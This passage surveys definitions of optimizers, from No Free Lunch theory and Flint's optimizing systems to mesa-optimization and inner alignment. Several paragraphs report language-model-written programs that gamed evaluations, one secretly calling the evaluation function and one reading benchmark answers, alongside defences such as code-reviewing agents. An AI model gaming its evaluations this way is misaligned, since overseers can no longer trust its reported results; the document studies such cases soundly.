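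Lockett suggests that optimizers with similar tables will perform similarly. That seems plausible as a rough guide, but the number of edits can be a poor measure of the difference in performance. An edit to a row that almost no run reaches will rarely matter, while an edit near the start can affect half of all runs. Wolpert and Macready had the better idea of also considering the distribution of objectives when judging similarity, because two algorithms may behave almost identically on the problems someone cares about and very differently on others.

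### How far this supports the behavioural view

The theory leaves mechanism out by definition, so it doesn't prove that mechanism is irrelevant. Wolpert and Macready allow only performance measures that depend solely on the trace, and they define an algorithm as a function, so on a given objective the trace depends only on that function. The theory does show that this description is rich enough to support substantive theorems, and that anyone who knew the whole function and the distribution of objectives could work out performance without examining the program.

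The definitions leave out how much time and computation an algorithm uses. Wolpert and Macready put wall-clock time outside the scope of their results and ignore the machinery that does the computing. Under their definitions, a program that picks its next point in a microsecond and one that takes a year are the same algorithm if they pick the same points. This simplification is uncomfortable when a language model proposes the candidates. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) puts the requirement at tens of thousands of model calls per run, and proposes comparing strategies by tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. The omission is a fault in this particular theory, and a defender of the behavioural view can accept it without much trouble because anyone can measure time and tokens from outside.

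The size of the table is a more serious difficulty. A deterministic algorithm that searches only 20 points, each with a value of 0 or 1, has 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible histories after 18 trials, and in each one it still has two points to choose between. A single run passes through only one of these histories, so observing the whole table takes at least 262,144 runs. For searches of a realistic size, no record of trials will ever determine the function.

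The early trials in a run don't guarantee anything about the later ones either. Wolpert and Macready conclude that, without further assumptions, an algorithm's behaviour so far on an objective doesn't justify predictions about its behaviour on the rest of that objective. A program that climbs for 18 trials and then descends has the same record over those 18 trials as one that always climbs. People make such predictions, often successfully, because they assume something about how the program works or where it came from. Reading the code is one way to check the assumption.

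### Optimizers that no person wrote

Evolutionary methods and language models now write many optimizers, so researchers often have programs that work well for reasons nobody planned. Lones (2021), in *Evolving Continuous Optimisers from Scratch*, built a system that is close to the mathematical definition. An outer loop calls each evolved program once per move, evaluates the point it chooses and passes the value back. The program can store information between calls and may execute at most 100 instructions per move. Selection depends only on the best values each program finds, and this can be enough to produce effective optimizers. Many of the evolved optimizers generalized to problems absent from their training, and they often outperformed existing ones, sometimes with rather unusual strategies.

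Results are less useful for explaining why one optimizer beats another, so researchers turn to the full trace. In *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery*, van Stein, Yin and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini write and revise optimizers for ten standard test functions in five dimensions. They logged every point each optimizer evaluated, up to 10,000 per run, and calculated how widely it searched, how close it stayed to its best point and how long it went without improving. The better optimizers concentrated more around their best point, converged faster and got stuck less. An outside observer could learn all of this without seeing the code. The researchers still analysed the code's structure to learn what the algorithms were as well as how they searched.

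Similar results also don't make two optimizers the same. *Framework for identifying the equivalence between Nature-Inspired Metaheuristics* (2026) statistically compares the results of optimizers with different names to test whether they are equivalent. The original particle swarm method, in which many candidate solutions move through the space and influence each other, had a "very strong" correlation with a variant of itself. Another algorithm's correlation was only "low" or "very low". On one similarity measure, however, the error tended towards zero for every algorithm compared, partly because of how that measure works. Equivalence on a test like this depends on the problems and the measure used, and is much weaker than computing the same function.

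Unlike Lockett's tables, *OptiCom* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model optimizers by their parts. It uses six components, including how optimizers gather information, change candidates, evaluate them and remember earlier attempts. Two combinations of components with the same table would be one point in Lockett's space but two in *OptiCom*'s. Describing the components separately lets a designer replace one and see what happens. On a geometry problem, an operator that repairs faulty candidates resolved 73.3% and 76.7% of trials in two kinds of failure, but only 20% when progress had stalled. Recombining candidates resolved 63.3% of the stalled trials. Each rate comes from 30 trials, and Wei and colleagues don't claim that the pattern is universal.

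Reading the code can also reveal an input that the trace leaves out. In *ADAPT for Science*, Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve optimizers for designing gravitational-wave detectors. They compared methods by their results on eight unseen detector layouts under the same time limit. Their full system, which also chooses the starting design, reached a mean loss of 0.204, compared with 0.452 for the best classical optimizer.

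The winning program was a modified version of Adam, a common gradient-based method. It multiplies each step by 0.05 + 0.95r², where r is the fraction of the budget that remains. After ten minutes, the multiplier is about 0.29 in a 20-minute run and about 0.58 in a 40-minute run. So the program could choose different next points after identical traces. Running it with several time limits would also expose this, but somebody would first have to think of doing that.

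Reading the code matters most when a program scores well by cheating. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash, a language model from Google, wrote cloud-scheduling programs that searched the running software for the evaluation function. The programs used this function to test candidates privately, then submitted the best. Wolpert and Macready count every point at which an algorithm evaluates the objective, including the neighbours that a hill climber rejects. The official record omitted the private tests, so the apparent trace of the search was false.

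The researchers found this by reading the programs. Once they understood it, they could use a behavioural filter, since genuine solutions reached about 0.01 and cheating ones typically exceeded 0.015. A cheating program with a modest score would still get through. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a second AI agent reads the code of each candidate that passes its evaluation. The agent excludes suspected cheats from the pool that produces the next generation, because one inflated score could otherwise spread the trick through the population.

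*ARES-LSHADE* (2026) describes a similar case involving an optimizer designed with a language model's help. An early version won on all 24 problems in a benchmark because it started its local search from the positions of minima listed in the benchmark's data. The perfect score made the developers suspicious, and they removed the component that did this. They now recommend that everyone who submits an optimizer declare which data fields it reads and how it uses them. Such a declaration contains very little information about how the optimizer searches, but others can use it to check whether the optimizer's choices depend only on the points it has tried and their values.

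## Systems that return to a target after disturbance

In the theory of search, an optimizer is a rule for choosing the next point to try, and the definition excludes whatever the rule works on. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) counts both the optimizer and what it works on as parts of an optimizing system. He defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from a wide set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, to a much smaller target set, even when something disturbs it on the way.

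One of Flint's examples is a sealed chamber that contains builders, food, materials and a blueprint for a house. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it in the morning. If someone scrambles all the atoms in the chamber, no builders are left and the house never gets finished. Every basin has an edge like this, and Flint says a system "dies" when it goes past it.

He describes these systems partly by their robustness, which is how many aspects of the system someone can disturb, and how severely, without changing where it ends up. He also describes them by their duality, which is the extent to which one part does the optimizing and another part undergoes it. A robot that moves a vase has high duality. It can still succeed if someone shifts the vase, but a small change to the robot's code may stop it altogether.

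Flint avoids the baseline that Yudkowsky's measure needs by treating the system as a whole and examining how it behaves after a push. A later reviewer of his essay noted that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because the system reaches the target from any state in the basin, including one it was pushed into. Flint acknowledges that mathematicians who study how systems change over time call such a target set an attractor. The clause is still useful in practice, since pushing a system is a good way to find out whether it has a basin.

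### Finding the square root of two

Flint's main example is a program that calculates √2 by minimizing (x² − 2)², which is 0 when x² = 2 and positive otherwise. It uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the estimate in the direction that lowers the objective. The slope of this objective is 4x(x² − 2), and each step subtracts the slope times a step size. With a step size of 0.05,

new x = x − 0.2x(x² − 2)

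At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the estimate rises by 0.2 to 1.2. The slope there is −2.688, so the estimate rises by 0.1344 to about 1.334. Suppose someone uses a debugger after the third step to overwrite the estimate with 2.

| Step | Left alone | Overwritten after step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.200 | 1.200 |
| 2 | 1.334 | 1.334 |
| 3 | 1.393 | 1.393, then 2.000 |
| 4 | 1.410 | 1.200 |
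| 5 | 1.413 | 1.334 |
| 6 | 1.414 | 1.393 |
| 7 | 1.414 | 1.410 |
| 8 | 1.414 | 1.413 |
| 9 | 1.414 | 1.414 |

The value 2 happens to lead straight to 1.2, so the program repeats its earlier path three steps late and gets the same answer. Software rarely recovers like this. Overwriting a variable that a web server is using to answer a request will probably make the server crash or return something wrong.

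Flint describes the basin as every number the computer can represent, which is too broad. With this step size, any starting estimate strictly between 0 and about 2.65 leads to √2. But 3 leads to −1.2 and then to −√2, which also minimizes the objective but isn't the intended root. An estimate of 4 leads to −7.2, then to about 64.6, and then ever further away. At 0 the slope is zero, so the program returns 0. Flint's own code uses a step size of 0.001, which widens the basin, but 0 still gets stuck and 30 still diverges. The definition still holds, because it allows a basin to have edges, but someone has to work out where they are.

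The program is also robust only to changes in its estimate. If someone changes the step size to 1, the estimate goes from 1 to 5 and then to −455.

If someone moves the stepping program from the first section to a different integer while it is minimizing x² − 6x, it steps back to 3. The exhaustive program from that section searches more thoroughly, but if someone changes its stored value for 6 to −100, it doesn't recover and returns 6 instead of 3.

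### From a valley to a bank balance

A ball in a valley is an optimizing system because it rolls to the bottom from any starting point, even if someone nudges it. It isn't very robust, since a barrier on the slope would stop it. If the valley also contains a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can overcome barriers, and Flint counts this as stronger optimization. But the robot also adds weaknesses. Cutting a wire could disable it, and flipping the sign in one calculation could make it carry the ball uphill.

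A satellite in orbit fails the test because a push puts it into a different orbit and nothing brings it back. Elsewhere in the essay, Flint lists a satellite's orbit as an example of a stable loop of target states. This is hard to reconcile with the satellite failing the test, because a satellite pushed off a stable loop would return to it.

A tree easily qualifies as an optimizing system, with a target set containing all the shapes it could have at full size. Cutting off a branch changes which of these shapes it reaches, but not its tendency to grow to full size, and a tree may even sprout again after someone cuts through the trunk. It has almost no duality, because it is hard to single out a part that does the optimizing. Natural selection explains where the seed came from, but it doesn't make this particular tree grow. The tree's DNA is a better candidate, but every cell has its own copy,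 and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell.

The bottle cap, Daniel Filan's counterexample to definitions based on results, doesn't count as an optimizer under Flint's definition, for two reasons. Flint takes both the basin and the target set to be all the arrangements in which the water is inside the bottle, so the system doesn't move from a larger set to a smaller one. Also, if someone puts a water molecule outside the bottle, it has no tendency to go back in.

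Only the second reason is strong. A critic pointed out that Flint could have chosen a larger basin, one that includes arrangements with water outside the bottle. A bottle with an ordinary cap isn't an optimizing system with either basin. But she imagined a bottle in a sealed room, with a cap that lets molecules in but not out. Every molecule would eventually hit the cap and end up in the bottle, so this would be an optimizing system. Such a cap would violate the second law of thermodynamics unless it had a source of energy, but the example still shows that a system's behaviour should decide whether it counts as an optimizing system.

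Flint treats the liver differently. He agrees that a man trying to make money, together with the economy around him, is an optimizing system, because the man can overcome many obstacles to a higher bank balance. The man needs his liver to do this. But Flint says there is no answer to whether the liver is the optimizer, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star is "doing" the orbiting. Anyone who asks this assumes that one part is responsible for what the whole system does, and in general no such part exists. He would drop the word "optimizer" and ask only whether the whole system optimizes.

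This seems right about the liver and the bank balance. But someone could still draw a smaller boundary around the liver and the blood, and find that this system returns to normal after a heavy meal. The bigger difficulty is that people often need to judge one part of a system. Someone deciding whether to release an AI system wants to know what it will do in many surroundings, most of which don't exist yet.

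To do this, one commenter on the essay proposed that an object solves a task if adding it to the task's environment turns the whole into an optimizing system for that task. The object's performance depends on how quickly and robustly the whole then reaches the target, and its generality depends on how many different tasks it can solve. The commenter noted that accounting software would qualify, because with a human user it forms a system that reliably produces correct accounts. Filan's problem also applies, since adding a liver to a man without one restores a system that makes money. The commenter suggested also requiring the system to withstand changes in what the human does. This would exclude the liver, because it does nothing to keep the man making money if he stops working.

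### Solving in one step

One objection to the definition is that it requires a path toward the target. Some programs take a formula for the objective, find its slope by algebra and solve directly for the point where the slope is zero. They produce the best option without ever holding a worse one, so there is no estimate to disturb. An optimization problem such as "find the x with the lowest value" doesn't involve time either, so it would be odd if the definition of an optimizer had to.

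Flint conceded that such programs are optimizers in the ordinary sense and that his definition leaves them out. If a bit flips during Gaussian elimination, a method for solving linear equations in a fixed sequence of operations, the error carries through to the answer. He also pointed out that many apparently direct methods contain a loop. The formula for the roots of a quadratic needs a square root, for example, and computers usually calculate square roots iteratively. But he went too far in calling direct methods extremely rare, because standard software routinely solves linear equations by elimination.

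In reply to the point about hidden loops, the objector rightly noted that the loop that calculates a square root has its own objective, which differs from that of the whole problem. An AI system might likewise use loops for small subproblems and then combine the results without a loop. Making sure that each loop had an acceptable objective then wouldn't guarantee anything about what the whole system was optimizing.

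Another commenter tried to fit the one-step solver into the definition. Before the solver runs, the memory cell for its answer could contain anything, and afterwards it contains the right answer, so the basin is every possible content of the cell. But the same argument applies to any program that writes a fixed output, even an arbitrary number, so it gives no sense in which the solver is more of an optimizer than other software.

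A better reply uses Flint's emphasis on whole systems. Suppose a one-step solver controls a heater. Every minute it reads the temperature, calculates the best setting by formula and applies it. If someone opens a window, the next reading is lower and the heater works harder. The calculation has no intermediate steps to disturb, but the room's temperature can be disturbed, and the room and heater together recover. The objection still holds for a solver that runs once and prints a number. That gap matters if the aim is to capture the meaning of "optimizer", but much less if the aim is to find systems that keep pushing the world in some direction.

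### Too many attractors

The definition also covers many things that hardly anyone would call optimizers. A critic listed a toaster, which browns bread however the slice is placed; a rocket that burns until its fuel is gone; and two chemicals that react until only the product is left. Flint himself agreed that a black hole pulling in surrounding matter would qualify. The stored-answer program also qualifies if it runs in a loop that keeps writing 3 to the same memory cell, because it then recovers from any overwriting of that cell in one step, faster than the stepping program does.

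*Defining optimization*, a reference page on agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they behave), accepts this consequence. It counts systems with attractors as optimizers but describes agents as the more interesting class. It also states that no formal definition is generally accepted yet. Accepting the consequence is consistent, but it leaves most of the problem to be solved by defining "agent".

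The reviewer who called the disturbance clause redundant thought the essay's main weakness was that its definition doesn't require learning. An agent can steer towards an outcome in a whole class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in, as Legg and Hutter's measure requires, whereas a ball can only roll down the slope it is on. Without a learning requirement, she argued, "optimization risks" would also cover pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different remedies from AI. She also noted that Flint claims some AI systems are optimizing systems but not agents, but gives a tree as the example of that category.

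The critic who discussed the toaster also described an animal starving in a place with no food. Whatever weight it starts at, it ends up with almost no body fat, so the system's target is a very thin animal. But the animal is looking for food the whole time. Knowing this attractor is enough to predict the outcome, but it gives the wrong idea of what the animal would do if it could leave.

### What counts as a state

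All of these verdicts depend on how we describe the system. The satellite fails if the target is its present orbit but passes if the target is wreckage on the ground, because drag slowly brings it down. If it has thrusters that correct its course, and we count them as part of the system, it also passes for its present orbit. If we don't count them as part of the system, they are a disturbance. Flint needs a rule for choosing between these descriptions but doesn't provide one.

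The sizes of the two sets are just as flexible. Adding memory cells that reset to zero after every step makes a system look like a more powerful optimizer. Ten such cells, each holding 0 or 1, multiply the number of states in the basin by 1,024 without enlarging the target set. Stuart Armstrong exposed the same weakness in optimization power with his two printers. The commenter who raised the memory-cell problem suggested always using the simplest description of the possible states, but he expected observers to disagree about which one is simplest.

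Flint also judges the universe by the size of its target set. The universe tends towards disorder, but almost all possible arrangements of matter are already disordered, so the target set is nearly as large as the basin. He concludes that the universe is either not an optimizing system or an extremely weak one. The critic with the one-way cap thought this was backwards, since a system that gets nearly everything into its target could equally well count as a strong optimizer. Flint's answer is more useful, because a target that includes almost every state rules out very little.

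Disorder also prevents any system from staying at its target forever. A sealed chamber with a tree in it, for example, will eventually contain only gas. Flint suggests either specifying a time limit or assuming an outside source of power. *Defining optimization* similarly allows that optimization may be only a temporary property of a system's path.

Some goals have no target set. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will try to go faster at any speed, so a ranking of states would fit better than a target. Flint worried that rankings would make every system an optimizing one, because people can always invent a ranking that the system's behaviour moves up. A commenter gave the counterexample of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone moves the rock outside the box, nothing happens in response, so only a ranking that treats all states as equal would fit. This persuaded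 Flint that a version with rankings might be possible, but it would need its own measure of how much a system optimizes.

### Changing the target

Flint also describes systems by their retargetability, which features in arguments about power-seeking AI. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it as robust as before. Changing a few memory cells could make the vase robot take the vase to another room. No microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley. A tree is somewhere in between, because growing leaves of another shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells.

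Flint treats how easily a system's target can be changed as one way to describe optimizing systems, but others require that the target be easy to change. One of them denied that water flowing downhill is optimization because nobody can easily change what "downhill" means for the water. He was willing to count iron balls rolling on a table with magnets underneath, since someone could move the magnets.

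The critic who raised the toaster example developed this into a definition. He defined an optimizer as something that a short edit could make score highly on any of a very wide range of other objectives. The edit must be much shorter than a description of the new system from scratch. Humans qualify because a change to someone's psychology could make them obsessed with paperclips. Evolution qualifies because changing which traits help creatures reproduce would send it in another direction. The toaster doesn't qualify, because its heating coils don't help make paperclips. He originally also required a high score on the present objective, but dropped this because people can optimize badly, for example by starting a war to improve matters and making them much worse.

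The edit has to be concrete. Otherwise "a toaster, except that it makes as many paperclips as possible" would count as a short edit. The edit also has to save a good deal of work, which is why the stored-answer program fails. Changing its 3 to a 5 takes one character, but writing a new program that prints 5 is hardly more work.

A huge collection of unrelated tricks, with a switch for choosing among them, would pass the test even though it has no general method. The critic didn't mind, because anything with so many abilities could be dangerous anyway. He also accepted that an alien drone that conquers planets purely by reflex would fail the test but be just as dangerous as an optimizer, so he doubted that the definition mattered very much.

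Two systems can behave identically before a change and still differ on the short-edit test, although the test appears to continue the behavioural approach because it concerns what a system would do after the change. Suppose the options are the integers from 0 to 999,999, and the objective is still x² − 6x. One program is the stepping program. The other has a table with an entry for every integer: "right" for 0, 1 and 2, "stop" for 3 and "left" for the rest. Both move one integer at a time and end at 3 from any starting point, and if someone moves them, they return to 3 in the same number of steps. By Flint's definition, they have the same basin, target set and robustness to changes of position.

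To move the target to 500,003, someone can change the 6 in the stepping program's objective to 1,000,006, but they would have to change 500,001 entries in the table. The stepping program's internal structure makes it easy to retarget, because it keeps the objective in one place and uses it at every step.

A defender of the behavioural view could reply that an edit is just another disturbance, whose effects anyone can watch. That is true, but watching from outside doesn't reveal where to make the edit or how small it was. One commenter on Flint's essay made a similar point about the size of disturbances. He noted that flicking a switch is enough to turn off a powerful AI, after which it doesn't optimize at all. He argued that nobody can usefully rate disturbances as large or small without already having some idea of which parts do the optimizing, and he preferred to define optimization by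 the computation a system performs.

However, a program can be retargeted with a short edit even if it doesn't search. One rule could replace the million-entry table: move right if the position is below 3, move left if it is above 3, and stop at 3. Changing the 3 to any other integer retargets the program, as turning a dial retargets a thermostat. The program never compares options or evaluates an objective, so whoever edits it must already know the new answer, whereas someone editing the stepping program only has to supply the new objective.

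## Defining an optimizer by the search inside it

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of options for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. By this definition, the stepping program that minimizes x² − 6x would be an optimizer. The one-line rule that moves towards 3 finishes at the same integer, but however reliably it does so, it wouldn't be an optimizer because it never scores anything.

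### What counts as search

The options can be outputs, plans, policies, strategies or something similar, so the definition covers very different systems. A learning algorithm searches through settings of a model's parameters, and a planning algorithm searches through plans. The exhaustive program from the first section also qualifies, because it searches through the integers from 0 to 7. The formula program arguably represents the objective, since it reads the objective's coefficients, but it doesn't qualify because it computes an answer directly without searching through alternatives.

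A program can be an optimizer even if its search is poor. For example, a program that picks two of the eight integers at random, scores both and returns the better one is still an optimizer, even though it finds the best integer only a quarter of the time.

A neural network can also qualify as an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, which learns to act by trial and error. It estimates the value of an action by looking ahead through a tree of possible futures, using its own internal representation of the environment. TreeQN's designers built in the tree search, but the 2019 paper is mainly about searches that arise during training without anyone designing them. If training produces a model that runs its own search, Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and the model a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). The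 mesa-optimizer is the whole network, not a smaller agent inside it. The objective the model uses in its search is its mesa-objective.

Explicit representation of an objective is harder to define. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Daniel Filan asked Hubinger about a badly written maze program. A variable called "my_utility" favours the longest path, but a function called "my_maximizer" finds the minimum. When the program applies the function to the variable, it returns the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the mesa-objective is the opposite of what "my_utility" specifies. Someone who could read only the names would infer the wrong objective.

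Filan then pointed out that real optimizers are imperfect, so they don't fully maximize anything. It seemed to him that one must either trust the label or say that the objective is whatever the program achieves, which would leave no difference between a mesa-objective and an objective inferred from behaviour. Hubinger replied that he was looking for good mechanistic descriptions, and that many models wouldn't have one that includes a search and a coherent objective. That is a sensible answer, but it requires someone to judge when such a description is good enough.

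### Why the definition looks inside

Hubinger and colleagues say that input-output behaviour doesn't determine whether a system is an optimizer. A larger version of the stored-answer program shows how strong this claim is. Suppose each integer from 0 to 7 has a value of 0 or 1, and a program must return the first integer with the lowest value. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible objectives. The exhaustive program can handle any of them by checking eight values. Another program could look up the right answer in a table of 256 answers.

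These two programs give the same output for every input, so a behavioural definition has to treat them alike unless it also counts time or memory. By the 2019 definition, the exhaustive program is an optimizer and the table is not. Whoever filled in the table presumably did so by searching, which makes the table a product of optimization rather than an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues classify bottle caps, and generally neural networks that classify images, in the same way.

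In the AXRP interview, Hubinger said he wanted a mechanistic definition so that he could predict what training would produce. Filan objected that behaviour might be easier to predict, because training mostly selects for behaviour and people understood very little about the insides of neural networks. Hubinger agreed with both points. But if two models behave identically throughout training, they get the same scores, so the reason training produces one and not the other must lie in the training procedure's other tendencies, such as a bias toward simple models. How simple a model is depends on its internals. For example, a short search procedure might produce behaviour that would take a very long list of rules to describe.

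This is a good reason to have a concept for systems that search, but a weaker reason to reserve the word "optimizer" for them, because the same argument applies to any other kind of algorithm that training might favour. The definition is also hard to apply in practice. When Filan asked how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said he had no idea, because nobody could look inside them well enough to know whether they were searching. He guessed that most weren't.

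Hubinger and colleagues express a more basic doubt in a footnote. They are ultimately worried about a system that optimizes for a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume, reasonably in their view, that a system with an internal search has enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

Either part of the assumption could fail. Search might not be necessary, because a system without it could consistently head for one thing if all of its rules happened to point that way. The definition would then leave out some of the systems that worry Hubinger and colleagues. Search might also not be sufficient. A system could search before every move but score its options by distance in one room, by colour in the next and by noise level in the one after that. The definition would then include some systems that don't pursue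 anything in particular.

### Three objectives in one maze

The maze with red doors from the first section helps to separate three possible meanings of a system's objective. The base objective is the criterion that training uses to select a model, which here gives the agent 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. The mesa-objective is the one the agent uses in its own search, if it runs a search. The behavioural objective is the one the agent appears to pursue.

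Suppose training could produce any of three agents. All three reach the door in every maze where the door is red. The last column shows where each one goes in a maze with a blue door and a red ball.

| Agent | How it chooses its moves | Mesa-objective | Destination in the new maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door planner | Compares routes and picks one that ends at a door | Reach a door | The blue door |
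| Red planner | Compares routes and picks one that ends at something red | Reach something red | The red ball |
| Red follower | Follows the wall until it sees red, then walks towards it | None | The red ball |

All three agents have the same base objective, but after training their moves depend only on what is inside them. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its mesa-objective in unfamiliar situations, even where that objective diverges from the base objective. They call the red planner pseudo-aligned because its objective matches the base objective in training but not everywhere. It worries them more than an agent that would get lost in the new maze, because it is still good at reaching its own goal there.

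They also divide the problem of giving an AI system the right objective into two parts. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a base objective that matches what people want. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. The red planner has an inner alignment problem. The red follower makes the same mistake in the new maze, but it has no mesa-objective, so by these definitions its mistake isn't an inner alignment failure.

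Both agents that head for the ball have the same behavioural objective, at least in these mazes. Hubinger and colleagues define a system's behavioural objective as the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (a family of methods for inferring an objective from behaviour) would recover. They concede that by this definition almost anything has a behavioural objective, even a brick. The brick's objective scores 1 for what the brick does and 0 for anything else, and knowing it doesn't help predict what the brick will do. They think a system that searches is more likely to have a behavioural objective worth knowing, because it selects its outputs by a single criterion.

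### People, keys and chests

Humans are the standard example of a mesa-optimizer. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes. Hubinger and colleagues describe plants as carrying out rules that evolution selected in advance. Human brains also pursue goals of their own, which can conflict with evolution's criterion, as when someone decides not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an analogy.

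In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett (2019) argued that humans don't fit the definition. When people walk around, look for food, talk or do their jobs, they rarely search through options and score them with an explicit function. Barnett suspects that the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives for an action, after habits and rules of thumb have narrowed the options. He doubts that it compares even these few against an explicit objective.

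His other objection uses an agent in a maze of keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it reaches and uses up one key to open each chest. During training, it gets a reward for each chest it opens, and keys are scarce. Suppose a training maze has 2 keys and 10 chests, so every key is worth having. If a later maze has 10 keys and 2 chests, only two keys are useful, but an agent that learned to go for keys may spend its time collecting the other eight anyway.

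Barnett suggests that a simple network, which passes information straight from input to output, could produce this agent's behavior with almost no search. Its rule could be to move towards a key if one is in sight and otherwise to follow the wall. Someone watching might still say that the agent is searching for ways to maximize its number of keys. This is a thought experiment, but if Barnett is right, the agent fails in just the way that worries people about mesa-optimizers without being a mesa-optimizer.

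Barnett concedes that the network does a tiny amount of selection. At the last step, it has a number for each possible move and picks the highest. The definition doesn't set a minimum size for the search space, so one could argue that this makes the network an optimizer. But a network that classifies images also picks the label with the highest number, and Hubinger and colleagues say that such networks are not, in general, optimizers. To exclude the classifier, the definition needs a further condition about what the numbers represent or how the network produces them. "Search" seems a fair description if the network produces the numbers by predicting where each move leads and scoring the result, but not if they come directly from a rule about nearby keys.

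One commenter objected that people do search, arguing that the 9/11 attackers must have searched through possible plans for ones that served their purpose. Barnett granted that terrorist organizations may deliberate in this way, as does anyone who lists options and their costs in a spreadsheet, but said he was talking about ordinary human action. Another commenter gave the more ordinary example of someone trying to get out of debt, and used three imaginary prisoners to argue that search can be important without explaining all of a system's behaviour.

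Barnett concluded that if people are dangerous without being mesa-optimizers, then other systems can be too. The argument is valid, but the examples of the attackers and the debtor weaken its premise. Perhaps people do the most dangerous things precisely when they search. To show otherwise, Barnett needed cases of serious harm in which search played no part. When the commenter who had brought up the attackers asked for realistic cases, Barnett admitted that he hadn't argued this point adequately.

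They also disagreed about the word "explicit". The commenter suggested that the connections in a person's brain might encode an objective function and that selection might continually train the person's habits. Barnett said he wouldn't call an objective explicit unless someone could easily extract it, and he expected that extracting any consistent objective from a brain would be very difficult. This makes the requirement clearer, but it fits badly with a definition meant to describe internal structure, because better tools for reading networks would make some systems count as optimizers without changing anything inside them.

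In the later AXRP interview, Hubinger said that people are mesa-optimizers but not central examples. Filan had asked whether he himself counted as one when he jumped at a loud noise or conducted an interview because it was in his calendar. Hubinger said that searching before every movement would take far too much computation, but that people can use search and planning to change their habits and then act on those habits. On this account, a person who makes a plan in January is still a mesa-optimizer while carrying it out in March. That may be right about people, but it stretches the definition, which describes a system that is searching, not one that searched earlier. If we stretch it far enough, it will be hard to explain why the table of 256 answers doesn't count.

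### What Mikulik would keep

Vladimir Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors, largely agreed with Barnett. In his reply to *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, he separated two claims. The first, which he called "Optimisers", is that agents are accurately described as optimizers, and he was happy to drop it. The second, "Mesa≠Base", is that however agents are best described, their goals are in general distinct from the reward used to train them. He considered the second claim the main point of the work on mesa-optimization and regretted that it had become so entangled with the claim about search.

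Barnett wanted to drop more, and preferred to talk about malign generalization, in which a system trained for one thing does something else after deployment, so bad that people would have preferred it to fail completely. He saw it as an advantage that this description doesn't mention goals or search, because a wrong theory can misdirect research. For example, researchers might build tools to find the objective a network maximizes even though the network has no such objective.

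Mikulik thought this went too far. He expected solutions to come from a definite view of how agents are structured. Although the idea of search assumed too much, he thought the idea of a goal did not. Even someone who treats goals as just a useful way to describe behaviour can distinguish a system's goal from the criterion used to select it.

Another commenter arranged the possibilities in three levels. At the most general, a trained system does something bad in an unfamiliar situation, for any reason. At the most specific, it contains an explicit search algorithm, a model of the world and a utility function. At the intermediate level, it makes sense to describe the system as pursuing a goal different from the one in training, however the system works inside. The commenter feared that most people who read the 2019 paper came away worrying about the most specific level, and he wanted them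 to test their proposed solutions against the intermediate one. Mikulik said he usually meant the intermediate level by "mesa-optimiser", though he admitted that strictly he shouldn't use the word that way.

Mikulik's position works well for the maze example because it treats the red planner and the red follower as cases of the same problem. Both pursue something other than what people trained them for. But if he doesn't require search, he needs another reason to say that the red follower's goal is "something red". If the reason is only that this describes its behaviour, his position is close to a behavioural definition. Mikulik resisted this conclusion, pointing out that neuroscientists can study how motivation works in the brain, so goals could have a mechanism other than search.

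### Steering without searching

Abram Demski (2019) wrote *Selection vs Control* partly in response to the idea of mesa-optimizers. He thinks people use "optimizer" for two different kinds of process. In selection, a system tries options, gets feedback on each and then outputs one. His main example is simulated annealing, a search method that repeatedly proposes a candidate, such as a set of weights for a neural network, and evaluates it. It can try any candidate, and a bad one along the way does no harm because only the final output matters.

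In control, a system has to act as it goes along. A heat-seeking missile has only one flight, so it can't try a thousand paths and keep the best one. Each turn affects which turns are still possible. Its sensors give it partial feedback on the way, but the full result comes only when it is too late to change anything.

The table applies the clauses of the 2019 definition to the missile and three more of Demski's examples.

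| System | How it steers | Represents its target explicitly? | Searches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Compares the room's temperature with a setting and corrects the difference | Yes | No |
| Plant | Responds to many conditions in many ways | Not in any obvious place | No |
| Guided missile | Tracks its target with a simple model and probably calculates its course by formula | Yes | Probably not |
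| Chess program | Considers very many moves and plays one of them | Yes | Yes |

Only the chess program satisfies the definition. A plant doesn't, although it achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings. The missile may have a model of the world, represent its target and calculate how to get there, but it still doesn't qualify, because it gets its course from a formula rather than a search. Demski wasn't sure how real missiles work, but his argument only requires that one could work this way.

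The chess program is both a selection process and a controller. It can't take back a move in the real game, so from the opponent's point of view it is a controller. Between moves it is doing selection, because it can examine one continuation after another and loses only time. Demski says that putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to build very powerful controllers, but he thinks that systems start to become "agent-like" somewhere before that stage.

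In the AXRP interview, Hubinger offered OpenAI Five as a possible example. It was a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level and clearly behaved as if they were trying to win. Hubinger guessed that they worked mainly through a large collection of rules of thumb, with little search and no very coherent objective inside. If his guess is correct, a system can play a long and complicated game against skilled people without being an optimizer in his sense.

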